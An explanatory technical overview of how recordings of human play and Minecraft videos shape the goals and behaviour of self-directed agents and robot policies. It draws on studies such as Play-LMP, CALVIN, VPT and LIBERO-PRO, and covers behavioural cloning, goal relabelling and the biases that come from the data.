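# Human play and video data as priors over the goals of self-directed agents

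## What does it mean for human activity to shape an agent's goals?

A self-directed agent is a computer program that chooses which goals to practise. It often controls a robot or a game character. For most artificial agents, an engineer or a user sets the task and the agent learns to carry it out. Researchers build self-directed agents because nobody can list in advance every skill a machine might need in a kitchen or an open-ended game, and because children seem to acquire many of their skills without such a list. Researchers also call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

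A self-directed agent can start by learning from recordings of people. The robot system Play-LMP learned from hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm around a table with no task in mind, and the Minecraft agent VPT learned from videos of people playing the game. Recordings of people acting in an environment with no assigned task are called play data. An agent's human prior is the tendency towards certain goals or actions that it takes from human data before it learns from its own experience.

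### Policies, rewards and goals

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At every step the agent is in some state, such as an arrangement of objects on a desk, and takes an action that leads to a new state. Its policy is the function that picks the next action given the current state. A reward function assigns a number rₜ to each step t, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total over an episode. The total is usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a constant γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

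A policy can also be learned directly from human behaviour. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action a person took in each situation, without using a reward. Plain video contains no record of these actions, but an inverse dynamics model can infer each one from the frames before and after it.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) proposes defining a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). z_g is a compact description, such as target coordinates for a block, a photograph of an open drawer or a sentence, and R_g is a function that measures progress towards what z_g describes. A goal-conditioned policy receives z_g along with its observations, so one network can open a drawer or press a button depending on the goal.

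A self-directed agent runs these parts in a loop. It observes the state, samples a goal, acts, scores its own attempt with R_g and updates its policy. More advanced designs also learn how to represent, score and sample goals. Many agents add hindsight relabelling, which treats the state an attempt ended in as if it had been the goal. If a failed attempt at the drawer pushes a block to the left, the agent can use it as an example of how to push the block left.

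Intrinsic reward is reward that an agent computes for itself, without being given a task. Colas and colleagues divide it into two families. The first rewards changes in what the agent knows (surprise, novelty, better predictions), and an agent driven only by this kind represents no goals. The second rewards control, meaning success at problems the agent sets itself, and only this kind makes an agent autotelic in their sense.

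*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) considers agents whose stream of goals never stops producing something new to an observer, and classifies them by where the goals come from. An agent is extrinsic if the process that generates its goals is outside it, as when the environment supplies a goal with each state. It is autotelic if that process is "fully internal to the agent", and teachable if the process is internal but other agents can influence it, for example with demonstrations, instructions or feedback.

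An agent trained on human recordings does not fit neatly into this scheme. It looks autotelic because nobody intervenes when it picks a goal. Yet people did influence the process, and demonstrations are on the list of ways to teach. But the teaching on that list involves a social partner, and a person whose gameplay video ended up in a dataset was not suggesting anything to anyone. Perhaps the agent is best described as autotelic while it runs, but taught beforehand by people who mostly did not mean to teach it.

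Human influence on an agent's goals can be desirable. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that decided everything alone and ignored human needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose letting people influence how an autotelic agent represents or samples its goals. Recorded human activity can influence both without a teacher present.

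### Why an open world calls for a bias among goals

Suppose a robot arm is mounted above a desk with a drawer, three buttons and a wooden block. If the block can lie on any of 10,000 spots, the drawer can stand at 20 depths, and each button can be up or down, there are 1.6 million possible states. A person would bother with only a few dozen of them, such as the drawer open, the drawer shut, the block inside the drawer, or the left button down. A goal drawn at random would almost certainly be pointless, such as having the block on spot 4,817, the drawer seven notches out and the middle button down.

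The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for whatever is new or surprising, but this has a well-known flaw called the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) attributes the problem to rewards that don't distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data reduces, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data reduces. Suppose the left button on the desk puts a random pattern on a small screen. No model could predict the next pattern, so the agent has reason to keep pressing. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses test environments of this type, in which the agent controls when the picture refreshes but not what appears.

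Experiments confirm the worry, though the severity varied. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment directly by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents eventually collected the maze's reward consistently. In the noisy environment of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), rewarding raw prediction error failed completely. The damage was milder in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025). A novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as a goal-conditioned agent, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-conditioned agent.

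An agent's attraction to noise is not by itself a reason to use human data, because it can be remedied without any. Hou and colleagues reward the agent for learning progress, computed as the expected prediction error of the previous version of its model minus that of the current version. The model never gets better at predicting a random screen, so the difference stays near zero and the agent's attraction to the screen fades.

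Learning progress cannot filter out tedious tasks. An agent can make progress on placing the block at spot 4,817, then at spot 4,818, and so on without end. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They took 15 tasks from the game that they considered interesting, added 90 dull variants (such as "collect N wood", for N from 2 to 10) and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed, and compared three ways of choosing what to practise. The agent learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks when it chose uniformly and 9 when it used learning progress. It learned 14 when it used learning progress together with a language model, GPT-3, which predicted which tasks people would find interesting, and the weight of the rest was cut to a thousandth.

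Even when the dull tasks counted, the agent with the filter for interest learned 82 tasks, compared with 55 using learning progress alone and 4 using uniform choice. Its advantage therefore wasn't just a result of the experimenters choosing which tasks were interesting. The human knowledge in the filter came from text, and whether recordings of play carry a similar bias is a separate question.

There is good reason to think that people, at least, bring a prior over goals to a new game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, told players nothing about its goal, and changed the graphics while keeping the rules the same. A different group of 120 people played each version. With the ordinary graphics, they took 1.8 minutes on average to finish. When plain coloured blocks replaced the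 objects, they took 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 reached the key before the door, which nearly everyone had done in the original. The average rose to 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks hid where the objects were, and to 20 minutes when every visual cue about objects was masked. Most of these changes barely affected a curiosity-driven agent playing a smaller version of the game, since it had no prior knowledge of objects to rely on. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike.

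So a recording of one of these players would show the player heading purposefully to the key and spending very little time at blank stretches of wall. An agent that learned from many such recordings should come to favour keys too. This is an inference, because Dubey and colleagues trained no agent on their players' behaviour. The players were also paid and told to finish quickly, which is quite different from free play.

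The same study also shows that human assumptions can hurt performance. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, 30 players immediately assumed that the princess was the goal, walked to her and ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

### Three places where human data can enter

A prior over goals, p₀(g | s), gives the probability of each goal in the current state before the agent has any experience of its own. The agent's goal distribution, meaning how often it pursues each available goal, starts as this prior and may change as the agent learns. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an autotelic agent as having a distribution from which it samples goals, a goal-conditioned policy and a reward function. Human data can shape any of these.

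Suppose somebody steers the arm at the desk for an hour with no instructions, and we cut the recording into 100 short stretches. Forty end with the drawer newly opened or shut, 35 with the block somewhere new (usually in the drawer), and 25 with a button pressed. None ends with the block balanced on the front edge of the half-open drawer.

If the agent draws its goals from these endings, the recording shapes which goals it proposes. The agent will work on the drawer 40% of the time and will never attempt the balancing trick.

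The person also pulled the drawer by its handle every time. The gripper could open it just as well by hooking the top edge, but a policy trained by behavioural cloning will use the handle. Here the recording shapes the agent's actions, and it would do so even if an engineer had written the goals.

Human data can shape how an agent's success is judged. Suppose an agent with the goal "open the drawer" pulls the drawer out by a finger's width. A video-text reward model scores how well a clip of the attempt matches the written goal, and the agent receives that score as its reward. If nearly all the clips the model learned from under those words end with the drawer fully out, a finger's width will probably score badly. A contact sensor with a threshold might have registered the drawer as open.

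Designers can mix these influences. One agent might take its goals from the recorded hour, learn its own movements by trial and error and check the drawer with a sensor, while another takes only its movements from people. In practice, the influences affect each other. Suppose an agent picks goals by learning progress, but its cloned policy can only open the drawer by the handle. It fails at every goal that requires the top edge, makes no progress on those goals, and stops choosing them. Its goal distribution ends up looking human, although no person proposed any of the goals. A strict judge of success has a similar effect, because the agent has no reason to pursue an outcome that never scores. A KL penalty, a training term that keeps the agent's action probabilities near those of a reference policy, can make the effect last. How often an agent opens the drawer is therefore weak evidence of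 where the habit came from. Finding the source would require replacing one ingredient at a time with one not derived from human data and checking whether the preference disappears.

### Copying a behaviour and acquiring a goal

Recordings of human activity show outcomes and, at best, actions, but never the person's goal. Someone who opened a drawer may have wanted the block inside, been curious about the contents, liked the sound it made, or opened it by accident while reaching for a button. If a stretch of recording ends with the drawer open, hindsight relabelling treats an open drawer as the goal. This is often a sensible guess, but it can be wrong. Behavioural cloning without a goal input does not require any guess about the goal, so an agent trained this way can reproduce the pull on the handle perfectly without having any tendency to bring about open drawers.

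An agent that has acquired the goal of opening the drawer and one that has only the behaviour normally look the same, but they differ when the usual method fails. If the handle is taped down, an agent with the goal should try something else, such as hooking the top edge, and should stop once the drawer is open. An agent with only the behaviour will tug at the handle, or at the place where the handle used to be. An easier check is to start with the drawer already open, because a copied pull may go ahead anyway. Neither check is conclusive. An agent may want the drawer open, in the relevant sense, but lack a second way to open it, so a fair test needs a substitute movement that the agent has been shown to perform for some other goal.

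Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, provide related evidence. They learn assigned tasks from demonstrations and do not choose their own goals, but they raise the same question about copying. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered the scenes of a standard benchmark on which such models succeed more than 90% of the time. When told to pick up the salad dressing, a model grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in its place. When the bottle was removed entirely, the model closed its gripper on air, and when the instruction was replaced with random letters, it still fetched the salad dressing. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) similarly found that models told to handle a different object in the same scene nearly always carried out the original task.

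These models mostly repeat habits from training, but some also respond to the scene or the request. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models closed it almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. When the researchers changed the request instead of the scene, three models ignored the change and went where the old task would have taken them. The other three, including π0.5, mostly responded by going to where the newly named object had been in training.

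To test whether π0.5 couldn't find the moved object or found it but was overridden, the researchers cut, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction affects the movement. One runs through the image, where the model links the object's name to a place in the current picture. The other runs straight from the words to the action. They also excluded reaches that habit could have produced by luck, which lowered the baseline to 29 reaches in 200 episodes. Reaches fell to zero without the image route and rose to 64 without the direct route. The same network therefore held something like an aim, which tracked the object, and a habit, which pulled the arm back to the old spot and usually determined the movement. In the original scenes, both led to the same place, and π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route cut. Someone who watched it only in those scenes could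 not have told which of the two was moving the arm.

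## How does unscripted play teach a robot which goals to reach?

Robots usually learn from demonstrations of particular tasks. Someone decides that the robot should open drawers, records a hundred good examples, and starts again for the next skill. For *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues instead recorded a person who had no set task. The person wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated arm in front of a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons that controlled lights, handling everything in as many ways as they could think of. In one episode described in *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020), which reused the set-up, the operator rolls the block to the right, opens and closes the drawer, rolls the block back, slides the door and presses a button. The largest dataset came to about seven hours.

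Lynch and colleagues model an operator who, out of curiosity or boredom, imagines a state to bring about, such as the block inside the cabinet, and then picks one of the ways the operator knows to reach it. The operator draws this behaviour b from p(b | s_c, s_g), where s_c is the current state and s_g is the goal.

This is a simplification, even by the paper's own definition of play, which comes from Gordon Burghardt, who studies play in animals. Under that definition, play is self-guided, varied, and more concerned with the activity than with its outcome. Someone who waves the block about for fun may have no end state in mind. But the method only needs each stretch of recording to show one way of getting from its first state to its last, which it does whatever the person was thinking.

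The team could in principle have built a robot with its own curiosity, but they considered this an open problem, since the robot would also need to know what can be done with drawers and blocks before it could play with them sensibly. The operator supplied both the curiosity and the knowledge, so the team wanted the human prior in the data.

### From a recording to a set of goals

The training program cuts windows out of the recording at random and applies hindsight relabelling to each. A 32-step window, for example, lasts just over a second, because the robot records 30 steps a second. In the simplest version of the experiment, each state is a list of 19 numbers: eight for the arm, six for the position and orientation of the block, and five for the door, the drawer and the buttons. Each action is a list of eight numbers that specify where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how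 far it should close.

Suppose the gripper holds the handle of a closed drawer at step 1, and the drawer is 12 cm open at step 32. The program takes the state at step 32 as the goal. At step 1, the policy receives the current state and this goal, and the correct answer is whatever the person did, perhaps a small pull backwards. At step 2, it receives the new state and the same goal, and the correct answer is the person's second action. One second of play therefore provides about 30 worked examples of how to open a drawer by 12 cm. A window that starts one step later provides another set, with a slightly different goal.

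Lynch and colleagues call the plain version of this method Play-GCBC, for goal-conditioned behavioural cloning on play. It minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g),

averaged over random windows. The loss is small when the policy π gives a high probability to the action aₜ that the person took in state sₜ on the way to s_g.

How often each goal appears in training depends on what the person happens to do during play, and nobody chooses the frequencies. If the recording contains N windows, and n(s, g) of them start in state s and end in state g, the policy practises getting from s to g in a fraction n(s, g)/N of its training examples. In the imagined hour at the desk from earlier, the person opened or shut the drawer 40 times, pressed a button 25 times and never balanced the block on the drawer's edge. An hour has 108,000 steps and almost as many windows. Each time the drawer opens or shuts,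 exactly 31 windows contain both the last step before the change and the first step after it. This gives 40 × 31 = 1,240 training examples for the drawer, 775 for the buttons and none for balancing the block. The drawer and buttons therefore appear in training in the same 40 to 25 ratio as in play, provided the person does not undo a change within the same second.

How long an object stays in one state also matters. If the person leaves the drawer open for 20 minutes while playing with the block, about 36,000 windows end with an open drawer. Almost all of them also start with one, so they teach the policy to leave the drawer alone but not how to open it. Goals later drawn for an agent from random frames of this recording would very often include "drawer open", mainly because the person left it open for so long.

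### Many ways to open a door

Play contains many routes to the same goal, because a bored operator tries different ones. From the same state and with the same goal, the operator grasps a door handle from above in one window of the data and from below in another. A policy that averaged these actions would drive the gripper into the middle of the handle. The policies in the paper avoid averaging because they can assign probability to several different actions at once, but such a policy might still move up at one step and down at the next.

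Play-LMP (for "latent motor plans") deals with this by adding a variable z, called a latent plan, that represents which route to take. It trains three networks together:

- Plan recognition, q(z | τ), sees the whole window τ and infers which plan the person was following.
- Plan proposal, p(z | s_c, s_g), sees only the first state and the goal, and gives a probability to each plan that might connect them.
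- The policy, π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g, z), chooses actions given the current state, the goal and a plan.

The combined loss is

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g, z) + β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z | s_c, s_g)),

with z drawn from the recognition network. The first term is the cloning loss again, but now the policy knows which route the person took, so it has only one answer to learn. The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to pull the proposals towards the plans people actually used. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

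The recognition network works only during training, because its input includes the end of the window. When the robot is in use, a person supplies a goal state, the proposal network generates a new plan about once a second, and the policy follows it. If people took the handle from above in nine windows out of ten, the proposal network should generate that route about nine times in ten. Play frequencies therefore shape the robot's methods as well as its goals. Lynch and colleagues plotted the plans inferred from 512 random windows and found that drawer movements and button presses fell in separate regions, although nobody had labelled either.

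### What the play-trained robot could do

To measure how much ground play covers, Lynch and colleagues took the 11 numbers that describe the objects, divided each into ten bins, and counted the distinct combinations that appeared. For equal collection time, play produced 4.2 times as many combinations as demonstrations of 18 tasks and 14.4 times as many as an arm moving at random. The demonstrations were narrow by design, so their lower count is unsurprising. Random movement wasn't limited to particular tasks, but it still covered far less than play because an arm moving at random rarely gets hold of anything.

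The count has a weakness: six of the 11 numbers describe the block, so an operator who only turned the block over could score well without touching a button. Play covers a wide range compared with demonstrations, but it is extremely selective compared with everything the numbers could describe. Dividing each number into ten bins gives 100 billion combinations, many of them physically impossible. Ninety minutes of play has only 162,000 steps, so the operator visited at most one combination in 600,000.

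Lynch and colleagues then tested Play-LMP on 18 tasks. Eleven involved moving the block, and the rest involved the door, drawer and buttons. One Play-LMP policy, trained on up to three hours of play, succeeded 85.5% of the time. Eighteen specialist policies, each cloned from 100 expert demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. With 30 minutes of play, a third as much data as the specialists had, Play-LMP effectively tied them at 71.8%. All of these policies received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images.

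People wrote the list of tasks and a person supplied the play, so the test partly measures how much their ideas of what to do at a desk overlap. Lynch and colleagues expect their method to work when the current state and goal are close to a pair in the recording. The score might have been much lower on goals that no person would think of.

The play-trained policies also performed better when the researchers moved the gripper up to 40 cm from its usual starting position, and they sometimes retried after a failure. One run of Play-LMP took three attempts to close the sliding door. In another, the arm knocked over the block it was supposed to lift, then picked it up from where it had fallen. Policies trained only on demonstrations did not retry, probably because people preparing expert demonstrations discard recordings of such mistakes, whereas play data includes operators dropping things and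 picking them up again.

The evidence that Play-LMP retries after failing is a handful of example runs, with no count of how often it happened. Retrying also doesn't require the policy to detect failure. Play-LMP has no component that checks for success, and the researchers used their success tests only to grade it. After a failed attempt, the policy has the same goal but starts from a new state. If people often got from that state to the goal during play, the policy produces the movements they used.

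### Putting play into words

A goal state is an awkward way to tell a robot what to do, because the user needs a picture of the finished scene. Software can turn any frame into a goal image, but it can't describe the frame in a sentence as easily. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) had people label less than 1% of the play by asking them what instruction would get the robot from the first frame of each sampled window to the last.

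They then trained one policy on both image goals and sentence goals. One network encodes the images and another encodes the sentences, and the policy receives codes of the same form from both. Each training step uses a batch of windows with image goals and a batch with sentences, and averages the cloning loss over the two. The robot learns most of its control from the unlabelled windows, so it needs the sentences mainly to learn which goal the words refer to.

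The policies in the table worked from camera images. The last column covers 925 chains of four instructions.

| Training data | Goal given as | Single tasks | Chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with language | Text | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Labelled and unlabelled play, cut to the same size | Text | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| All play, no language | Goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| All play, small share labelled | Text | 68.6% | 52.1% |
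| As above, with a pretrained language model | Text | 74.1% | 61.8% |

Goals given in words worked as well as goals given as pictures, and training on play worked better than training on demonstrations, even with equal amounts of data. The policy trained on demonstrations did far worse than the specialists in the 2019 study, perhaps because a single network now had to learn all 18 tasks from images.

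The pretrained language model also helped with unfamiliar wording, raising the success rate from 37.6% to 60.2% on about 15,000 instructions reworded with synonyms. Lynch and Sermanet stress that this taught the robot no new behaviours but let people ask for existing ones in more ways. The arm sometimes flipped into an awkward position and got stuck, probably because human operators avoided that position during play and so never recorded a way out of it. A person could free it by typing further instructions.

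Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021) turned this approach into a public benchmark, *CALVIN*. They collected 24 hours of play in four versions of a simulated desk, which gave about 2.4 million steps and some 40 million overlapping windows. They paired 1% of the data with language. People wrote more than 400 instructions, but a program matched them to windows by checking the simulator's state against definitions of 34 tasks. For example, opening the drawer means moving it at least 10 cm, and lifting a block off the table means raising it at least 5 cm.

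Play-GCBC treats every window of play as a success at reaching its own last frame, so a window in which a drawer opens by a finger's width is a valid example of opening it that far. CALVIN's program gives the same window no drawer label because the movement is below its threshold. The operators supplied the movements, but the thresholds reflect the benchmark designers' judgement about which movements to name and how much movement each name requires.

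### How uneven is play?

Training goals follow play frequencies, which matters if people spread their attention unevenly. Lynch and colleagues assume that the operator does not fixate on one object and ignore the others, but they call this assumption brittle for an agent that keeps learning over a long time and might come to prefer some kinds of play. Mees and colleagues observe that some tasks occur less often than others, especially those that require another task first. For example, an operator can take a block out of the drawer only after someone has put one in. They give no figures, though their task detector could produce them, and there seems to be no published count of how often operators did each task in either dataset.

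Related experiments suggest that an imbalance would affect how well a robot learns each behaviour. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) ran controlled tests on CALVIN's simulated desk. In one, the robot had to open the drawer or move the sliding door depending on whether a light bulb was on. Policies cloned from imbalanced data did worse at the rarer behaviour. *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation* (2025) started with the same number of labelled examples for each task and added more by automatically cutting up unlabelled play. Some tasks gained many more examples than others, and performance on those tasks tended to improve more. But the cutting method failed to find examples of certain tasks, so its counts don't measure how often people did them.

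Researchers also influence how often each goal appears in play data, sometimes with a single instruction. CALVIN's three operators had no training and knew nothing about the tasks to come, but they were told to "explore the environment without dropping objects from the table". The example sequence in the 2019 paper ends with the operator dropping the block off the table, a goal that presumably appears in very few of CALVIN's training windows. For *PLATO* (2022), a study of play with simulated objects, the researchers showed their human player the evaluation tasks and asked for each to be represented about equally. The player was free to do other things as well, and the researchers hope that future play can be truly freeform. Data collected under such instructions reflects what people choose to do at a desk less closely than the word "play" suggests.

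### A person still chooses the goal

None of these robots is a self-directed agent. Play-LMP needs a goal state from a user, and its successors need a typed instruction, because they are trained with the goal as an input. Play-GCBC, for example, learns π(a | s, g), the probability of an action given a state and a goal. The recording also contains information about p(g | s), the probability that a person in that state would pursue that goal, but training doesn't require the network to output it.

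So play determines which goals the robot can reach and how well, but the user chooses which ones it pursues. If a user asks for the block balanced on the edge of the drawer, the robot will try but most likely fail. A self-directed agent that kept failing might stop choosing that goal, like the agent that could open the drawer only by its handle. But neither version of the 2019 method has a component that chooses goals.

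### What researchers use play for now

The first CALVIN baseline, which followed Lynch and Sermanet's method, succeeded on 53.9% of single tasks and completed almost no chains of five instructions, partly because it confused red blocks with blue ones. Within months, *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2022) reported substantially better results with another single policy learned from play. In an evaluation from *RoboSeed* (2026), a model succeeded in 3,625 of 4,054 attempts, or 89%. That rate isn't directly comparable with 53.9%, because the robot attempted tasks in chains and reached each later task only after completing the earlier ones.

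CALVIN's role has changed along with the scores. *Chain of World* (2026) trains only on the recordings with language descriptions and leaves out the unlabelled play. The *RoboSeed* model learned from 17,870 demonstrations. Used this way, CALVIN is a large set of examples of 34 named tasks, and the training goals depend more on the labels than on what the operators freely chose to do.

The variety of the play may still help. *CounterAlign* (2026) proposes a way to correct weaknesses of behavioural cloning, but found only a small improvement on CALVIN. One explanation it offers is that CALVIN already covers many arrangements of objects, with about 41,800 steps per task. LIBERO, the benchmark where some models reached for objects that were no longer there after scenes were altered, has 6,800. *CounterAlign* did not test this explanation separately.

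Researchers increasingly record free play with bare hands instead of teleoperated robot arms. For *MimicPlay* (2023), a person followed their own curiosity and played by hand with the objects in each scene for ten minutes, and the researchers added 20 teleoperated robot demonstrations for each training task. *MimicDroid* (2025) uses play videos to train a humanoid robot's policy for in-context learning, meaning that the policy picks up a new task from examples it receives as input, with no further training. The videos include one hour of real play, filmed with an ordinary camera, and eight hours of simulated play. To recover the actions from the real video, a program estimates the hand's position in every frame and treats the hand's next position as the action at each step. Collecting the real recordings takes much less effort than teleoperated play because nobody has to steer a robot.

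Other projects use play to build world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. *PlayWorld* (2026) trains them on robots' autonomous play. *PlayPolicy* (2026) trains a policy on people's teleoperated play, then has it control the robot by itself to collect the play data for such a model. Unlike Play-LMP, the policy takes no goal as input, so when it runs, no user tells it what to do with the object in front of the robot.

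## What do agents trained on gameplay video do when given no goal?

A policy that takes no goal as input and was trained by behavioural cloning does what people in its recordings tended to do next. The best-documented case is VPT, a Minecraft agent from OpenAI. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) let it play for an hour at a time without instructions and counted what it collected and made.

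Minecraft takes place in a large, randomly generated world of blocks. In survival mode, players start with nothing. They hit trees to get logs, turn the logs into planks, and use the planks to make a crafting table, which they need for most tools. A wooden pickaxe lets them mine stone for better tools, which eventually let them mine iron and diamond. Players don't have to follow this sequence, and many prefer to build, explore or fight.

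### From videos to a policy

Minecraft videos are plentiful, but they rarely show which keys the player pressed. The team therefore paid contractors $20 an hour to play while a program recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. At first the team told them only to play survival mode "like you normally would". Later it also assigned specific tasks, such as collecting as much wood as possible.

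An inverse dynamics model was trained on 1,962 hours of this material, a mixture of general play and wood collecting. The model receives 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, and infers the keys and mouse movement at each frame. For example, if a tree trunk cracks and then disappears, the player was holding down the attack button, and if the whole scene slides to the left, the player was turning right. Because the model also receives the frames that follow each action, it doesn't need to infer what the player intended. On recordings kept out of its training, it got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

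The team then ran the model over about 70,000 hours of web video and trained a policy on the inferred actions. The policy minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

where o₁ to oₜ are the frames up to now and aₜ is the inferred action. This is the Play-GCBC loss without the goal s_g, and with a history of images in place of a single state. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

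Human players press nothing in 35% of frames, because they are waiting, thinking or away from the keyboard. Early versions of the policy did nothing far more often, frequently in 95% of frames, so the researchers deleted the idle frames from the training data. The finished policy therefore learned from players who seem never to pause, which affects how it pursues things more than what it pursues.

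### Choosing the videos

In the robot play studies, researchers furnished the desk where the operators sat. The VPT team couldn't control what people did in web videos, but they chose which videos to use. Their search terms included "minecraft survival for beginners", "let's play minecraft episode 1" and "i made a new minecraft survival world". When a video had a title and description, they rejected it if either contained a word such as "multiplayer", "timelapse" or "animation". This left about 270,000 hours of video.

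A second filter cut the total to 70,000 hours. Five workers labelled 8,800 still images by whether they showed survival mode and whether a logo, webcam picture or other overlay covered part of the game. They recognised survival mode by the rows of hearts and drumsticks that show a player's health and hunger. A classifier trained on their labels then kept only the stretches of video that looked like survival mode without overlays. Most of the video it discarded for reasons other than overlays was probably of other games or of creative mode, in which players have unlimited blocks and never go hungry.

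These choices removed many human goals from the data. The training videos would rarely have shown someone spending a month on a cathedral in creative mode or running a shop on a server with friends. The team's reasons were practical. They wanted videos that matched their test environment, and they expected a larger model trained on everything to play survival mode well too.

The search terms may have influenced the policy more than the survival filter did. A policy conditions on what is on the screen, so one also trained on creative mode could have learned to behave differently when the hearts and drumsticks were missing. But the hearts don't distinguish a beginner's first episode from an expert's hundredth, because they appear in both. Searching for first episodes shifts what players typically do in the survival footage towards punching trees and away from, say, automating a farm.

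People who upload videos may also play differently from people who don't, since they have an audience to entertain. One possible sign of this is that, after seven passes through the web videos, the policy kept getting better at predicting them but got worse at predicting the contractors' play. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently or the game may have looked different in their recordings.

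### An hour without instructions

The researchers placed the finished policy in new survival worlds and averaged its results over 2,500 episodes, each lasting 60 minutes, or 72,000 actions. It regularly chopped down trees, which would almost never happen by chance. Even a player already facing a tree must attack for 60 consecutive frames to collect one log. The researchers estimated that an agent attacking at random would manage this with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

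The policy also turned logs into planks and occasionally made a crafting table. It swam, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, and killed zombies. It picked flowers and made dye from them, and it found villages and took rare items from their chests. Sometimes it climbed by "pillar jumping", repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath itself. Nobody rewarded any of this, so these habits must have come from the videos.

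It was much worse than people at longer sequences. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and never made any tools. The contractors' figure may be slightly inflated because the team asked some of them to start a new world every 30 minutes, and they needed a new table in each world. But this could not account for an almost 29-fold difference.

The policy might often start making a crafting table and fail, so the gap does not show that it rarely tries. A proficient player needs about 970 actions to make a table. If a policy set out to make one but had a 0.2% chance at every action of switching to something else, it would finish only 0.998⁹⁷⁰, or 14%, of its attempts. Long projects would therefore be rare among its achievements even if it began them as often as people do, while quick ones such as picking a flower would be almost unaffected.

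Counts of finished items depend on both which goals the policy tries and how well it pursues them. To separate the two, researchers would have to record what it starts as well as what it completes. Baker and colleagues describe the policy's hunting, looting and flower-picking mainly in words and example videos, so readers can't tell how much of its hour it spends on each.

### Goals or patterns of action?

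The VPT policy doesn't have goals in the sense that Colas and colleagues proposed, since it contains neither a goal description nor a measure of progress. It could still behave as if it had goals, because the people it imitates had them. If g stands for whatever a player was trying to do, then the players' behaviour satisfies

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ_g p(g | o₁, …, oₜ) p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g).

The first factor in the sum is the probability that someone with this history is pursuing goal g, and the second is the probability that such a person takes a given action next. A perfect clone would match the left-hand side exactly. It could do this by inferring the likely goals and acting on them, and Baker and colleagues describe cloning as a task in which the model must infer intent. But the training loss measures only how well the network matches the left-hand side, so a network that learned which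 actions follow which scenes could do equally well without representing any goal.

Suppose 60% of players who have just collected logs go on to make planks, 30% keep chopping and 10% chase a nearby pig. An agent that imitates these players well will do these things in roughly the same proportions. Once it has opened the crafting menu, it will probably keep crafting, because people with the menu open usually do. An observer would therefore see an agent that seems to have picked a goal and stuck to it.

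A person and the policy should behave differently after an interruption. A person who has to fight off a zombie on the way to making a table remembers the table afterwards, but the policy has only its recent frames to go on. If those show only the fight, it may return to crafting because it has logs in its inventory, or it may go after the pig. Another test would be to give the policy a crafting table at the start and see whether it makes another anyway, much like starting the robot with the drawer already open.

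### Changing what the policy imitates

If recordings determine what an untasked agent does, different recordings should produce different behaviour. The closest thing to an experiment on this is a later stage of the VPT project, in which the researchers continued the cloning on one of two smaller datasets. One contained the first five minutes of web videos whose descriptions mentioned things like a new world or a first episode. The other contained recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house out of wood, sand and dirt, using nothing better than stone tools.

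| | Early-game videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 3,000 hours | About 420 hours |
| Origin | Part of the original web data | New recordings by contractors |
| Actions | Inferred | Recorded |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| New behaviour | None | Wooden and stone tools |

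The increases are relative to the original policy. At first sight, they suggest that a few hundred hours of people playing with a particular purpose can outweigh 70,000 hours of general play. The contractors often spent their first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, and the policy learned to do the same.

But the datasets differed in several other ways. The policy had already trained on the early-game videos, so training on them again could only make familiar behaviour more frequent. The house-building set was new to the policy and included the keys people had actually pressed.

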